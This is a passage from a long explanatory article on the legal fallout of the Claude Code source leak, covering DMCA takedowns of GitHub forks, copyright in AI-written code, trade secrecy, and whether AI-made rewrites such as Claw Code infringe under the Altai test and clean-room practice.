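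The first half is riskier for a sender because it states as fact that the belief rests on "the representative number of forks I have reviewed", and senders know whether they have reviewed any. There is no public evidence of whether Anthropic's counsel did. If they opened a few dozen forks of the leaked copy, they can argue that they thought these were representative, since GitHub does not define the word. If they opened none, they knowingly made a false statement, and the protection for honest belief would be of little use. Even then, a court might decide that a false claim about a review is not a misrepresentation that material "is infringing", which is what section 512(f) covers.

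Wilful blindness would be difficult to prove. A developer would need evidence that Anthropic suspected the network was full of legitimate forks and chose not to check, even though the company had no reason to want those forks gone. Shihipar's explanation also helps Anthropic, because if the engineers knew how the public repository's network worked and the lawyers did not, the people who made the declaration may have believed it.

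A sender's conduct after a takedown notice can matter too. *sending DMCA notices about uncopyrightable work might be willful blindness, or not* (2025), a post on law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, describes a dispute over a design for a 3D-printed cube. Its designer, Leszczynski, had sent takedown notices as the "creator and copyright owner". The US Copyright Office later refused to register the cube because it was a useful article, a functional object whose design could not be separated from its use. Leszczynski did not withdraw the notices, and this bore on whether he had acted in good faith. Anthropic withdrew its claim soon after developers reported the problem, which would count in its favour and limit any damages.

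The oath on GitHub's form is broader than the statute's, mainly because the form puts "under penalty of perjury" before the statements about accuracy and authority, while the statute puts the phrase between them.

| Statement in the notice | Under the statute | On GitHub's form |
|---|---|---|
| The sender may act for the copyright owner | Penalty of perjury | Penalty of perjury |
| The information is accurate | Ordinary statement | Penalty of perjury |
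| The use is unauthorised | Good-faith belief | Good-faith belief |
| All or most of the forks infringe | Not required | Penalty of perjury |

The last row is the important one for the disabled forks, but the broader oath may add little in practice. Perjury requires a person to state something they do not believe, so an honest mistake is not perjury under either the statute or GitHub's form. The federal perjury law also applies to written declarations only where the law requires or permits a sworn statement, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that a company's web form qualifies. The false-review scenario would again be the most dangerous for the sender.

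### No known lawsuit

No lawsuit over the disabled forks had come to light by early December 2026, nor had any counter notice from a fork's owner. Anthropic's retraction removed the reason for a counter notice. It also left little to sue over, because a developer who lost access to a fork for a day would have trouble showing a financial loss. The court in *Lenz* allowed a claim for nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a wrong, and section 512(f) lets a successful plaintiff recover legal fees. A developer could therefore sue without showing a financial loss, but would have to pay lawyers first and prove what Anthropic's counsel knew. Civil copyright claims must be filed within three years, so the forks' owners have until about the end of March 2029.

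GitHub does not appear to have changed its rule either. In July 2026, it still offered senders of takedown notices the same sentence to use for large fork networks, without asking them to check who owned the network's root repository.

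## What rights Anthropic had in the leaked code

Anthropic might have had little or no copyright in some of the files it wanted removed. US copyright law protects only what people create, and the company had said publicly that Claude wrote most of Claude Code. Anyone who sends a takedown notice claims to own a copyright in the material. People seldom question that claim when the material is source code, because a company normally owns the copyright in what its programmers write.

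### The source of the 90% figure

Jenkins quotes the claim most commentators relied on, that "around 90% of Claude Code is written with Claude Code". The figure came from Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported it two months before the leak in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. In the same article, a company spokesperson estimated that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code across Anthropic. Boris Cherny said AI wrote all of his code and that he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. He said he had completed 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before.

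These estimates came without a definition, and the definition makes a large difference. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, gives two figures for Claude's share of all the company's code. The executives' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experiments. Claude's share of the lines that went into production was just over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic calls the production figure conservative because it cannot trace every line and because other automatic tools produced some of the rest.

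In late 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of Anthropic's merged code. The share approached 90% only when it included scripts that people ran once. Redwood, an AI safety group, based its estimate partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

The 90% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how much text Claude produced, and it may not apply to the leaked files. Some of those files may also be older than the estimates. Before Claude Code's release in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's code, so people may have written much of the first version. The Claude Code team may have used Claude more than other teams did, however, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much early code remained in March 2026.

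The figure also does not measure who made the creative decisions, which is what matters for copyright. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work. The figure is the same whether an engineer plans a module, rejects two drafts and has Claude restructure the third, or types a single sentence and accepts the result.

### What counts as human authorship

In the leading case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler asked the US Copyright Office in 2019 to register an image generated by the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built. He named the machine as the sole author. The Office refused, and Thaler sued.

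In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Millett wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Under the Act, a copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's surviving spouse and children, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. These rules make little sense for a machine, and where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

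Companies can own copyrights because the Copyright Act treats an employer as the author of its employees' work, and Anthropic would own the copyright in Claude Code this way. But the court read the rule as passing on a right that begins with a human author, so Anthropic has no copyright in a file that no person authored.

The court did not decide how much a person has to contribute. Thaler had told the Office that the image lacked human authorship, and he argued too late that he was its author because he had made and used the machine. Judge Millett added that people can still hold copyright in work they make with AI if the person, not the machine, is the author.

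The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, four weeks before the leak. It gave no reasons, Bomboy reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) points out that the justices can still take up the question in another case. Sena Evren, who writes a newsletter on the law of AI products, noted after the leak that no court had yet applied the human-authorship rule to code from an AI tool.

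The U.S. Copyright Office has been more specific than the courts. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), it says copyright covers AI output only where a person "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Writing prompts is not enough, but a person can meet this standard by creatively arranging or modifying the output, or by supplying their own work in a form that remains perceptible in it.

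*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, a report by the U.S. Copyright Office, draws on a dispute between an artist and the charity that had commissioned a sculpture from him. An appeals court held that commissioning the work and giving detailed suggestions did not make the charity an author, because such directions are only ideas, which copyright does not protect. On this view, a person who writes a prompt resembles the charity.

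Repeated prompting doesn't make AI output copyrightable either. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Copyright Office compared claims based on repeated prompting to claims based on hard work alone, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). This is awkward for Anthropic, whose engineers work largely by instructing an AI agent, checking the result and instructing it again.

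Copyright protects how a program is written but leaves others free to copy what it does. Engineers might argue that they control code more tightly than an artist controls a generated picture, since they can specify exactly what a program must do and test whether it does it. But that is control over the program's function, so having it does not make them its authors.

In Evren's typical example, an engineer asks Claude Code for a module that limits how often a service accepts requests. Claude Code plans the work, writes five files and goes through three versions, and the engineer reviews the result, runs the tests and merges it. Evren thinks people probably have copyright in modules they substantially redirected and probably none in code they accepted unchanged, with everything in between unclear. Cherny's output suggests that a good deal of Claude Code may be close to code accepted unchanged,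 since completing 27 pull requests in a ten-hour day would leave an average of 22 minutes for each.

### A verbatim copy of the whole program

Two US law firms differ in emphasis on whether copyright protects code written largely by AI. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* states that code an AI system largely created "is not protectable expression under copyright law", but accepts that human selection, arrangement and editing can qualify. Dykema's *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (2026) emphasizes the human contribution, arguing that engineers can have rights in how they selected, arranged, revised and tested such code, even if AI wrote 90% of it.

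For the notice of 31 March, the choice between them matters less than it first appears, because the copies were complete. If Venable's rule applies strictly and the 90% figure describes the leaked files, anyone may copy the lines Claude wrote. But a full copy of the 512,000 lines also includes about 51,000 lines that people wrote, or roughly 1,000 printed pages, and copying those without permission infringes copyright unless an exception such as fair use applies. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court said that even a slight amount of creativity is enough for copyright protection.

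According to Dykema, Anthropic has that claim and a second one, based on the creative choices its engineers made in selecting and organising the code Claude generated. Reed Smith, another law firm, explains that this second kind of right covers the output as a whole but not the AI-generated material by itself. A complete copy reproduces the whole arrangement, so it is the easiest kind for Anthropic to challenge.

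A Ninth Circuit precedent on nonhuman authorship, *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), involved a religious book that both sides believed celestial beings had dictated. The court held that the supposed divine messages had no copyright but that the book as a compilation did, because people had chosen the questions they put to the beings and so shaped the order of the answers. Kristen Maaherra lost because she had copied the entire text.

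If prompts are treated like the questions and Claude like the celestial beings, the case gives Anthropic a respectable argument. But the argument is limited because Claude may have chosen much of the program's structure itself, and organising files purely for efficiency is not the kind of creative choice that copyright protects.

Under either firm's approach, someone who posted only a single file that Claude had written and nobody had changed would have a good defence. But they would struggle to identify such a file, because only Anthropic could match its files to engineers' edits and instructions. This uncertainty also makes the rewritten versions a harder legal question than the copies.

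Anthropic also had no claim to the outside software components in the source map, since any rights in those belonged to other people.

Even so, the notice against nirholas/claude-code and its true copies appears to have had a basis. Anthropic very probably owned some copyright in the program, and a complete copy would have included the protected material. Doubts about AI authorship gave users a possible defence, but they did not make the notice false, since the law requires only that the sender honestly believe the copying was unlawful.

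### Why registration matters

An author owns a copyright as soon as the work exists in a fixed form, and a company can send takedown notices without registering the work. But as Millett notes, US authors must generally register a work before they can sue for infringement. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Copyright Office must act on an application before the applicant can sue. If the Office refuses registration, the applicant can still sue but must notify the Office, which may join the case to argue that the work does not qualify.

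If a user sends a counter notice, the copyright owner has about ten business days to sue and first needs the Copyright Office's decision on registration. Ordinary applications often take months, but for an extra fee the Office aims to decide within about five working days. Anthropic could therefore probably have met the deadline even if it had registered nothing before the leak.

To register the code, Anthropic would also have had to disclose Claude's role. The US Copyright Office told two US senators in a letter that applicants must identify and disclaim AI-led elements, according to Managing IP's *US Copyright Office clarifies criteria for AI-generated work*. An applicant who fails to disclose such material and does not correct the record risks losing the benefits of the registration, as National Law Review explains, and the Office may cancel it.

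The disclosure can be brief and need not go line by line, but it would create an official record that Anthropic did not claim copyright in much of its product, and any defendant could use that record in court. Users who had posted the leaked source also had good reason not to risk a lawsuit by sending a counter notice. That may be why the leak has not led to a ruling on AI-written code.

A work can be registered even if it includes AI-written material. Schliep (2026) reports in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* that the Copyright Office had issued more than 6,000 registrations for such works. It is harder to say what these registrations cover. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the artist Jason Allen is challenging the Office's refusal to register an image he made with more than 600 prompts and then edited in Photoshop. The Office accepted that the edits were human work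 but would not register the underlying AI-generated image. The case was still undecided when Evren wrote about it in 2026. A ruling that Allen's prompts made him an author would considerably strengthen Anthropic's claim to code its engineers obtained by prompting.

The registration date also affects how much money a copyright owner can recover. US law allows statutory damages, which do not require proof of financial loss, and legal fees only if the owner registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. Dykema treats the leaked source as unpublished, which helps Anthropic against a fair-use defence. But for an unpublished work, a registration made after 31 March would have come too late for these remedies against copies that were already online. If the accidental release counted as publication, Anthropic had until the end of June to register, so on this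 point it would have been better off arguing that it had published the code.

### Trade secrecy after an accidental leak

A trade secret claim would avoid the problem of authorship, because trade secret law protects valuable confidential information regardless of who or what produced it. It can therefore cover code that Claude wrote, as well as methods and plans, which copyright does not protect. Dykema lists several of these in the leak, including a system for organising Claude Code's memory across sessions, a background mode called KAIROS and internal names for unreleased models. But section 512 notices cover only copyright claims, so Anthropic would have to go to court to enforce a trade secret against a user.

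According to Venable, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information as a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not generally know it. Courts also increasingly expect the owner to identify the secret with reasonable specificity, so a description like "our source code" may not be enough.

Anthropic can argue that it took reasonable measures to protect the source code, because it normally distributed only the compressed program. The law does not require perfect precautions, so one packaging mistake does not prove that Anthropic's were unreasonable.

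Anthropic had already made a similar mistake in February 2025, which would make a trade secret case harder to win. Venable lists source maps among the things a company should check before each release. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed its safeguards. That may have reassured customers, but it would hurt in a trade secret case because it implies that the normal procedure still had no effective check.

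The Act also covers people who learn a secret through someone's mistake and use it when they know, or should know, what happened, so an accidental disclosure does not automatically free everyone to use the information. The exception is for people who had already materially changed their position before finding out. Chaofan Shou's post described the code as leaked, so people who copied it after reading the post would have difficulty claiming they didn't know.

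They could argue that the code was no longer secret. California courts considered a similar argument in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. In 1999 a program called DeCSS, which unlocked encrypted DVDs, spread across the internet. The association that licensed the encryption sued Andrew Bunner and others who had posted it, and a trial court ordered them to stop. A state appeals court overturned the order in 2004, because the program had spread so widely by the time of the order that the association probably had no secret left to protect.

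The judges did not say that every online posting destroys a secret. If a posting is obscure or short-lived, competitors may never learn what was in it, and the owner may keep its rights. That possibility is the best legal argument for removing a leak quickly. A company that removes a file after an hour, when 20 people have seen it, can plausibly say that the contents are not generally known. Prompt removal also shows that the company still treats the information as confidential.

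Anthropic acted on the day of the leak, but that was probably too late because the code had already spread widely. Venable warns companies not to confuse takedown with recovery. In the DVD case, the association could at least allege that someone had obtained its secret improperly before the program spread, whereas Anthropic had published the file itself.

The takedowns may still help Anthropic protect secrets that weren't in the leak, such as the model weights and later versions of the program. If Anthropic ever has to prove that it guards those secrets carefully, a quick response in March 2026 would be useful evidence. Anthropic probably lost any trade secret claim against the public over the leaked code and plans within the first day, because they had already spread.

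### The charge of inconsistency

Many critics found it hard to sympathise with Anthropic, because the company had relied on fair use to defend its own copying of books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for using their books to train Claude. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that the training was fair use but that fair use did not cover the millions of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded for a permanent library. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each book covered.

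Dykema replies that the company's positions are not formally inconsistent, because whether a work has copyright is a separate question from whether a particular use of it is fair. A company can argue that training a model on books is fair use without denying that authors have rights in them. Posting an entire program online, where competitors can use it in place of the original, is a very different use and much harder to defend.

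That answers the legal charge about training. It is a weaker answer for the pirated library, where Anthropic copied complete works from sources that had no right to distribute them. Someone who downloaded the leaked source could say they had done much the same on a far smaller scale. But Anthropic would not lose its rights in Claude Code because of its conduct towards authors. Courts can refuse to help an owner who has behaved badly, but generally only when the misconduct relates to the right the owner is trying to enforce.

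Anthropic promotes Claude by saying that it writes nearly all of the company's code, but a copyright claim depends on what Anthropic's engineers contributed. This tension has received less attention than others and could matter more in court. A defendant would start with Cherny's statement that he no longer made even small edits by hand. Anthropic would have to answer that such remarks described who typed the code, not who designed it, or that its figures for the AI-written share were imprecise. Redwood Research's criticism that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had overstated that share would help the company in a copyright case.

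## The rewritten versions made within hours

On the morning of the leak, the developer Sigrid Jin replaced a copy of the leaked source on his GitHub account with a new Python project called Claw Code, which he had made with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's notice did not name the project, and it stayed online. Its first version could not do what Claude Code does, although some reports implied it could. A working program followed, written in Rust.

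### From leaked copy to Python project

Jin worked at an AI start-up and was one of Claude Code's heaviest users. The Wall Street Journal had reported ten days earlier that he put 25 billion tokens (fragments of text) through the tool in a year. He quoted the article in the README, or introductory page, of Claw Code (2026). He also wrote there that he woke at 4 a.m. to a phone full of messages about the leak, and that his girlfriend in Korea worried Anthropic might take legal action against him just for having the code on his machine. So he "ported the core features to Python from scratch" and published the result before sunrise.

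Jin probably meant 4 a.m. Pacific, which is 7 a.m. Eastern, because his saved changes carry Pacific time stamps. At 4 a.m. in Korea, it was still the previous afternoon in the United States, and Shou had not yet announced the leak.

Jin's repository first held the leaked TypeScript. He published the earliest surviving Python version, *Claude Code Python Porting Workspace* (2026), under his GitHub user name, instructkr. The attached message records that the old TypeScript snapshot "has been removed from the repository history". Jin explained in the README that he had studied the exposed code to learn how it worked. He then had legal and ethical doubts, partly after reading an essay published earlier that month about AI rewrites, and no longer wanted the snapshot to be the project's main source.

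Git keeps earlier versions of a project, so deleting the leaked files would have left them in its history. Jin therefore replaced that history with a single commit, a saved set of changes, that contained only the new material. Forks that other people had already made still contained the leaked source.

| Eastern time, 31 March | Event |
|---|---|
| By 4:23 a.m. | Shou announces the leak |
| About 7 a.m. | Jin wakes up, by his own account |
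| 10:17 a.m. | Jin's commit leaves only the Python version in the repository |
| 11:16 a.m. | A new README announces a Rust version and claims 30,000 stars |
| 5:08 p.m. | A collaborator is refining commands in the Rust version |
| 7:10 p.m. | The README claims 50,000 stars |

The 10:17 commit came about 20 minutes after sunrise in San Francisco, slightly later than Jin's account suggests, but collapsing the commit history would also have erased any earlier Python version.

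Anthropic sent its notice the same day, but the hour is not public. Dykema says the rewrite came before GitHub could process the takedown, which fits the first press reports of disabled repositories on 1 April. It is unclear whether Jin removed the snapshot before or after Anthropic sent the notice. Either way, his repository was outside the network that GitHub disabled, since it soon had far more forks than that network had repositories.

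### What the Python version could do

The first version had eight Python source files, compared with about 1,900 in Claude Code. The Python files held descriptions of the original's parts, lists of its commands and tools, and a program that printed a summary of the porting work. Jin wrote in the README that it was "not yet a complete one-to-one replacement for the original system". In the commit message, he listed equivalence with the original's behaviour under "Not-tested".

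The Python code grew later but kept the same purpose. Claw Code's documentation page *Python Parity Tracker* describes a program with more than 20 subcommands that loads lists of Claude Code's commands and tools and simulates a session with them. The program does not contact an AI model or run real tools. Another 28 packages are placeholders for parts of Claude Code.

If a user asked each program to fix a bug in a file called login.ts, Claude Code would open the file, send the relevant text to a model, and make the edits the model proposed. The Python program would compare the words of the request with its lists and report which commands or tools seemed to match, but it would not fix the bug.

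The first version of the rewrite was eight small files that reproduced an outline of the core agent architecture, not a working one. It cannot be a translation of 512,000 lines, although Dykema wrote that a developer had used AI "to translate the entire codebase". Jenkins describes a rewrite of "the core agent architecture from scratch", which is closer on the amount but still overstates what the first version reproduced.

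The description "from scratch" is also misleading, because according to Jin the session began with "reading the original harness structure", though he did not record which leaked files Codex read. The program also had a command that compared it with a local copy of the leaked source, which a developer could keep outside the published repository.

Jin also called the project a clean-room rewrite. A clean-room rewrite must be written by people who have not seen the original code, and Jin had studied it. The term was not in the 10:17 README but appeared in the one published an hour later. Jenkins quotes the project's later claim that "independent code audits" had found no proprietary Anthropic source in it, and points out that this remains legally untested without a direct comparison with Claude Code.

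### How an AI agent ports a program

Porting a program means moving it to another programming language. An AI agent first reads the original and lists its modules, commands and tools, and how they depend on each other. It then writes a replacement for each part, usually starting with the ones other parts depend on. Finally, it runs tests and corrects its code until they pass.

To rewrite a tool that reads part of a file, for example, the agent finds in the TypeScript that the tool needs a file name, a starting line and a number of lines, then writes a Python function with the same three inputs. It tests the function on a five-line file by requesting two lines from line 2. The original returns lines 2 and 3, but the new function returns lines 3 and 4 because Python numbers list items from zero and the agent didn't subtract one. The agent detects the mismatch, changes the function and reruns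 the test. It can repeat this process for hundreds of functions without a person reading any of them.

Jin directed Codex through oh-my-codex, an add-on by the developer Yeachan Heo. One of its modes has several agents review work in parallel, and another keeps an agent working and checking until it finishes a task.

As a rough estimate, a programmer who finished 100 tested lines a day would need 5,120 working days, or about 20 years, to rewrite 512,000 lines. An AI model that produced five lines a second would need about 28 hours, and ten agents working in parallel could finish in under three. These assumed speeds exaggerate the difference because the AI's figure leaves out testing and repairs.

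Access to the source also saves time, because developers who want to imitate a program can read its rules in the code. With a closed program, they normally have to work out those rules from how it behaves, including in rare cases they may never think to try.

Anthropic has itself relied on AI porting since the leak. Claude helped port Bun, the toolkit behind Claude Code, to Rust. Jarred Sumner wrote that Claude Code had used the Rust version since a release on 17 June 2026 and "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code (*Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, 2026). In a conversation with Willison, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said that rewriting software had become a good idea for developers with good tests, because "a codebase is a spec". He was talking about companies' own programs, but a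 leaked codebase can also serve as a specification.

Checking a port can be harder than writing it. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes moving the service that customers' programs use to reach Claude from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. But users of a live system often depend on quirks that its tests don't cover, so Anthropic checked the new service against the old one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

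People who ported Claude Code from the leak were at a disadvantage in checking their work. A source map covers the files that go into the finished program, which normally do not include the developers' tests. Jin had a detailed specification but probably lacked Anthropic's tests for checking a program against it. He could have compared his version with an installed copy of Claude Code, but his commit message records only tests of the new Python files.

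### The Rust version

The Rust version was under way within about an hour of the Python commit, and Jin promised that it would be "the definitive version of the project". Like the Python version, it was mostly the work of AI agents. According to Claw Code's README, oh-my-codex produced the initial structure, and a second add-on, oh-my-opencode, directed the agents that wrote most of the program. One of those agents, Sisyphus, worked on the connection to AI models, the command-line program and the plugin system, and carried out what the README calls a "cleanroom pass".

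The README does not explain that phrase. If it means an agent went through the finished code to remove resemblances to the original, that process is not the clean-room method.

Jenkins reports that xAI, which makes the Grok models, gave Jin credit to use them, which Jin said "greatly helped" with the rewrite. By then, AI tools from OpenAI and xAI had helped imitate a competitor's product, although there is no sign that either company directed the work.

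Unlike the Python version, the Rust version is a working agent that calls a model and uses real tools. On 1 April, Claw Code began presenting it as the current product. The Decoder repeated a Wall Street Journal report that a programmer had rewritten the code "in different languages", which probably refers to these two versions. The report's claim that the rewrite kept the code available despite the takedowns fits the Rust version better than the Python one, though neither preserved Anthropic's text.

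The developers continued to measure the Rust version against Claude Code, using the Python program as a checklist of which original commands and tools had a Rust equivalent.

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that dates from 2025, though some accounts also describe it as a product of the leak. The oh-my-opencode add-on directs OpenCode agents, so OpenCode was one of the tools used to build the Rust version.

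### What the stars show

A GitHub star is a bookmark that any user can add with one click. It shows that someone noticed a repository, but not that they downloaded the program, ran it or thought it was any good. Stars belong to the repository rather than to particular files, so they remain when the owner replaces all the files.

In the 11:16 README, Jin claimed that the Claw Code repository had passed 30,000 stars "in just a few hours after publication", but the Python version was then only 59 minutes old. If the time stamps are right, he was counting from when the repository held the leaked source. Some of the stars that reporters credited to the rewrite were probably from people bookmarking the leaked code.

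According to Claw Code's README that evening, the repository had reached 50,000 stars within two hours of publication. It had taken a few hours to reach 30,000, so the claim could be true only if Jin had restarted the count with the Python version.

Claw Code gained about 72,000 GitHub stars on its first day and 100,000 within a week, according to Picklee's Korean article *Claw Code, Claude Code 소스 유출 계기로 등장한 오픈소스 AI 코딩 에이전트*. Dykema reports 100,000 in one day, which is probably too high. Claw Times found the 72,000 figure in the project's own press release, and its developers had no reason to understate its popularity.

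Jenkins and Heise both call Claw Code the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history, but GitHub gives that title to OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that Peter Steinberger started in November 2025. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars by 26 August 2026, roughly twice Claw Code's highest count.

Claw Code may still have had the faster start. AI Insight Log's *How OpenClaw Overtook React as GitHub’s Fastest‑Growing Project* reports that OpenClaw set a one-day record of 25,310 stars in January 2026, and Claw Code's 72,000 would be nearly three times as many. But the same article credits OpenClaw with 100,000 stars in under 48 hours, which would require at least one day far above that record, so it is uncertain which project started faster.

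The number of forks is more unusual. The table adds two later counts for Claw Code, from *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (There's AI For That) and *Claw code* (Gitpedia).

| Repository and source | Stars | Forks | Forks per 100 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw Code, press release in Claw Times | 72,000 | 72,600 | 101 |
| Claw Code, There's An AI For That | 161,396 | 101,024 | 63 |
| Claw Code, Gitpedia | 192,918 | 109,979 | 57 |
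| OpenClaw, GitHub | 388,000 | 81,000 | 21 |

At first, Claw Code had about one fork for every star. Between the two later counts, it gained only 28 forks for every 100 new stars, much closer to OpenClaw's ratio. The most likely explanation is that people forked the repository in the first days to save a copy because they expected a takedown.

The reported 82,000 forks and 84,000 stars very probably belonged to Jin's repository. The two numbers are almost equal, which matches the repository's early ratio of forks to stars, and they fall between the first two counts for Claw Code.

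### The project after the first week

Jin's repository later moved to a group called ultraworkers. The maintainers locked it during the transfer and worked in a second repository, claw-code-parity, before reopening the original. By then the project was almost entirely in Rust, which makes up 95.8% of the code in one later copy of Claw Code.

The maintainers also changed how they described the project's origins. In one README, they promise more than "the archive of leaked Claw Code", evidently because someone had replaced "Claude Code" with "Claw Code" throughout. Another version drops Jin's story of the night and calls the project "a community response to the Claude Code exposure".

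By mid-2026, Claw Code's maintainers listed the Rust program as the main version and the Python code as a reference and checking tool. Users needed an API key, a code that gives a program access to a company's AI model, because neither the leak nor the rewrite included one. They also had to build the program from source. Starlog's *Claw Code* notes that the project had 190,000 stars but no ready-made download. The star count is therefore a poor measure of how many people use it in place of Claude Code.

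AI agents also did much of the maintenance. One README describes Claw Code as "autonomously maintained by lobsters/claws — not by human hands"; "lobsters" is the project's name for its agents. The maintainers offer the program under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. The latest detailed descriptions date from the middle of 2026, so its condition late that year is less certain, but there is no known takedown notice against it.

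## Whether a takedown notice can reach a rewrite

Anthropic could properly use a takedown notice against Claw Code only if the project contains protected expression from Claude Code. According to wshoffner.dev, "Anthropic can't touch those rewrites" because they are clean-room work in a new programming language, but a program in a new language can still infringe, and the Python version did not follow the clean-room method. Those points don't show that Claw Code infringes, which depends on what its code has in common with Anthropic's.

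### Ideas, expression and translation

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures, systems and methods of operation from copyright, even when they appear in a protected work. Copyright law therefore allows anyone to write a coding agent that reads files, asks a model what to do next and runs commands, even if they learned a technique for doing so from the leaked source.

But copyright owners also control derivative works, and the statute's first example of one is a translation. A French edition of an English novel shares hardly a sentence with the original, but it needs permission because it keeps the characters, scenes and order of events. Dykema applies the same principle to software, saying that a version in another programming language may be a derivative work if it incorporates protectable expression from the original. Its developer would own at most the new parts,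 so adding features would not defeat a takedown notice.

Commentators disagree about how much of the original a rewrite must retain for a takedown notice to apply. Evren gives the legal standard as "substantial verbatim reproduction", which would exclude almost every rewrite in another language. Gregg and Koustenis write in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* (2026) that courts also consider a program's structure, sequence, organisation and logic. The case law supports Gregg and Koustenis, although courts often find much of a program's structure unprotected.

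### The three steps of the Altai test

The best-known method for comparing programs comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1992. A programmer who moved from Computer Associates to Altai took source code with him and used it to write about 30% of one component of an Altai product. When Computer Associates sued, Altai had eight other programmers rewrite the component. According to Gregg and Koustenis, Altai kept the first programmer out of the project and locked the original code away. Altai had to pay damages for the copied version, but the court held that the rewritten one did not infringe.

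The court compared the programs in three steps:

1. Abstraction: describe the original program at several levels, from its overall purpose through its modules to the individual lines of code.
2. Filtration: at each level, remove whatever copyright does not protect. This includes ideas, choices that efficiency dictates, features that outside conditions such as the operating system require, and material in the public domain.
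3. Comparison: check whether the other program copied any of what is left, and how important the copied parts are to the original as a whole.

Courts filter out efficient choices under a doctrine called merger. When an idea can be carried out in only a few sensible ways, copyright protects none of them, because protecting one would come close to protecting the idea itself.

A lawsuit by Anthropic would probably fall under Ninth Circuit law. The Ninth Circuit has its own two-part test for similarity, but it also separates protected from unprotected elements before comparing programs, and in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) it called the *Altai* approach appropriate for software.

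### A permission check, taken apart

Suppose a company sells a coding agent called Otter, and people wrote all of its code. One routine decides whether a command needs the user's permission. It splits a compound command into parts, refuses any part on a banned list, and allows harmless ones, such as listing files. It scores the rest from 0 to 10 under each of four headings that the engineers invented: reach, regret, noise and secrets. Sixty rules, grouped under those headings, set the scores. If the total is above 12, Otter shows the message "This one has teeth. Run it?"

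A command to delete a folder might score 3 for reach, 8 for regret, 1 for noise and 1 for secrets. The total is 13, so Otter asks.

Abstraction yields the routine's purpose, its general method, the organisation of its rules and its actual text. A court might then filter them like this:

| Element of the routine | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before a dangerous command | Filtered out | It is an idea |
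| Adding up risk scores and applying a limit | Filtered out | It is a method |
| Splitting commands at symbols such as && | Filtered out | The command language dictates it |
| Checking the banned list first | Filtered out | There are few efficient alternatives |
| An open-source component that reads commands | Filtered out | It belongs to someone else |
| The choice of headings and grouping of the 60 rules | Compared, after argument | Other engineers could have organised the rules differently |
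| The source text, comments and messages | Compared | They contain the engineers' own wording |

The sixth row would be the hardest for a court to decide, because Otter's owner would argue that the four headings were a creative choice, and a defendant would argue that they were part of the scoring method.

Suppose Maya has an AI agent translate the routine into Python, function by function. Every line changes, but the headings, the grouping of the rules and the message about teeth remain. Omar reads the same source and writes a Python program that asks for permission whenever a command would change something outside the project's folder. He has taken little more than the idea of asking first. Both have read the original, but probably only Maya infringes.

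For Claude Code, a court would also have to filter out whatever Claude wrote without enough human creative input. If no person made the creative choices in a module, Anthropic could lose a claim over even a close translation of it.

### The clean-room method

Omar would have to persuade a court that his program copied nothing from Otter's protected parts. The clean-room method makes this easier to prove. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* describes the method. A "dirty team" studies the original program and writes a specification that describes what the program does but not how its code does it. A "clean team", whose members have never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification alone. The teams keep records as they work so the company can later show where the new code came from.

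For Otter, the specification could require the program to ask before deleting a folder, but it could not include the four headings or the text of the message. Gregg and Koustenis note that Phoenix Technologies used the method in 1984 to reproduce the basic software that starts an IBM personal computer.

Copyright law doesn't require a clean room. To win an infringement case, an owner must prove that the defendant copied from the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected expression. A clean room gives the defendant evidence against both claims, but a defendant without one can still win if the result isn't substantially similar. In *Altai*, the trial court assumed for the sake of analysis that the programmers of the new version had access to the original, and Altai still won.

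The Python version of Claw Code had no clean team, because both Jin and his AI agent had worked from the leaked source. Reed Smith asks whether AI agents could fill both teams' roles if a developer kept them apart. Jin could have had one agent write a specification from the leak, then had a new agent write the code from that document alone, with no access to the leaked files. He mentions no such separation in his account of the night, and even with it, he would still have been directing both agents with the original in mind.

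### The dispute over chardet

Programmers had argued earlier that month about a similar case involving chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding, the system for storing letters as numbers. Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 and released it under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, its maintainer for more than a decade, wanted a more permissive licence, partly because the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library.

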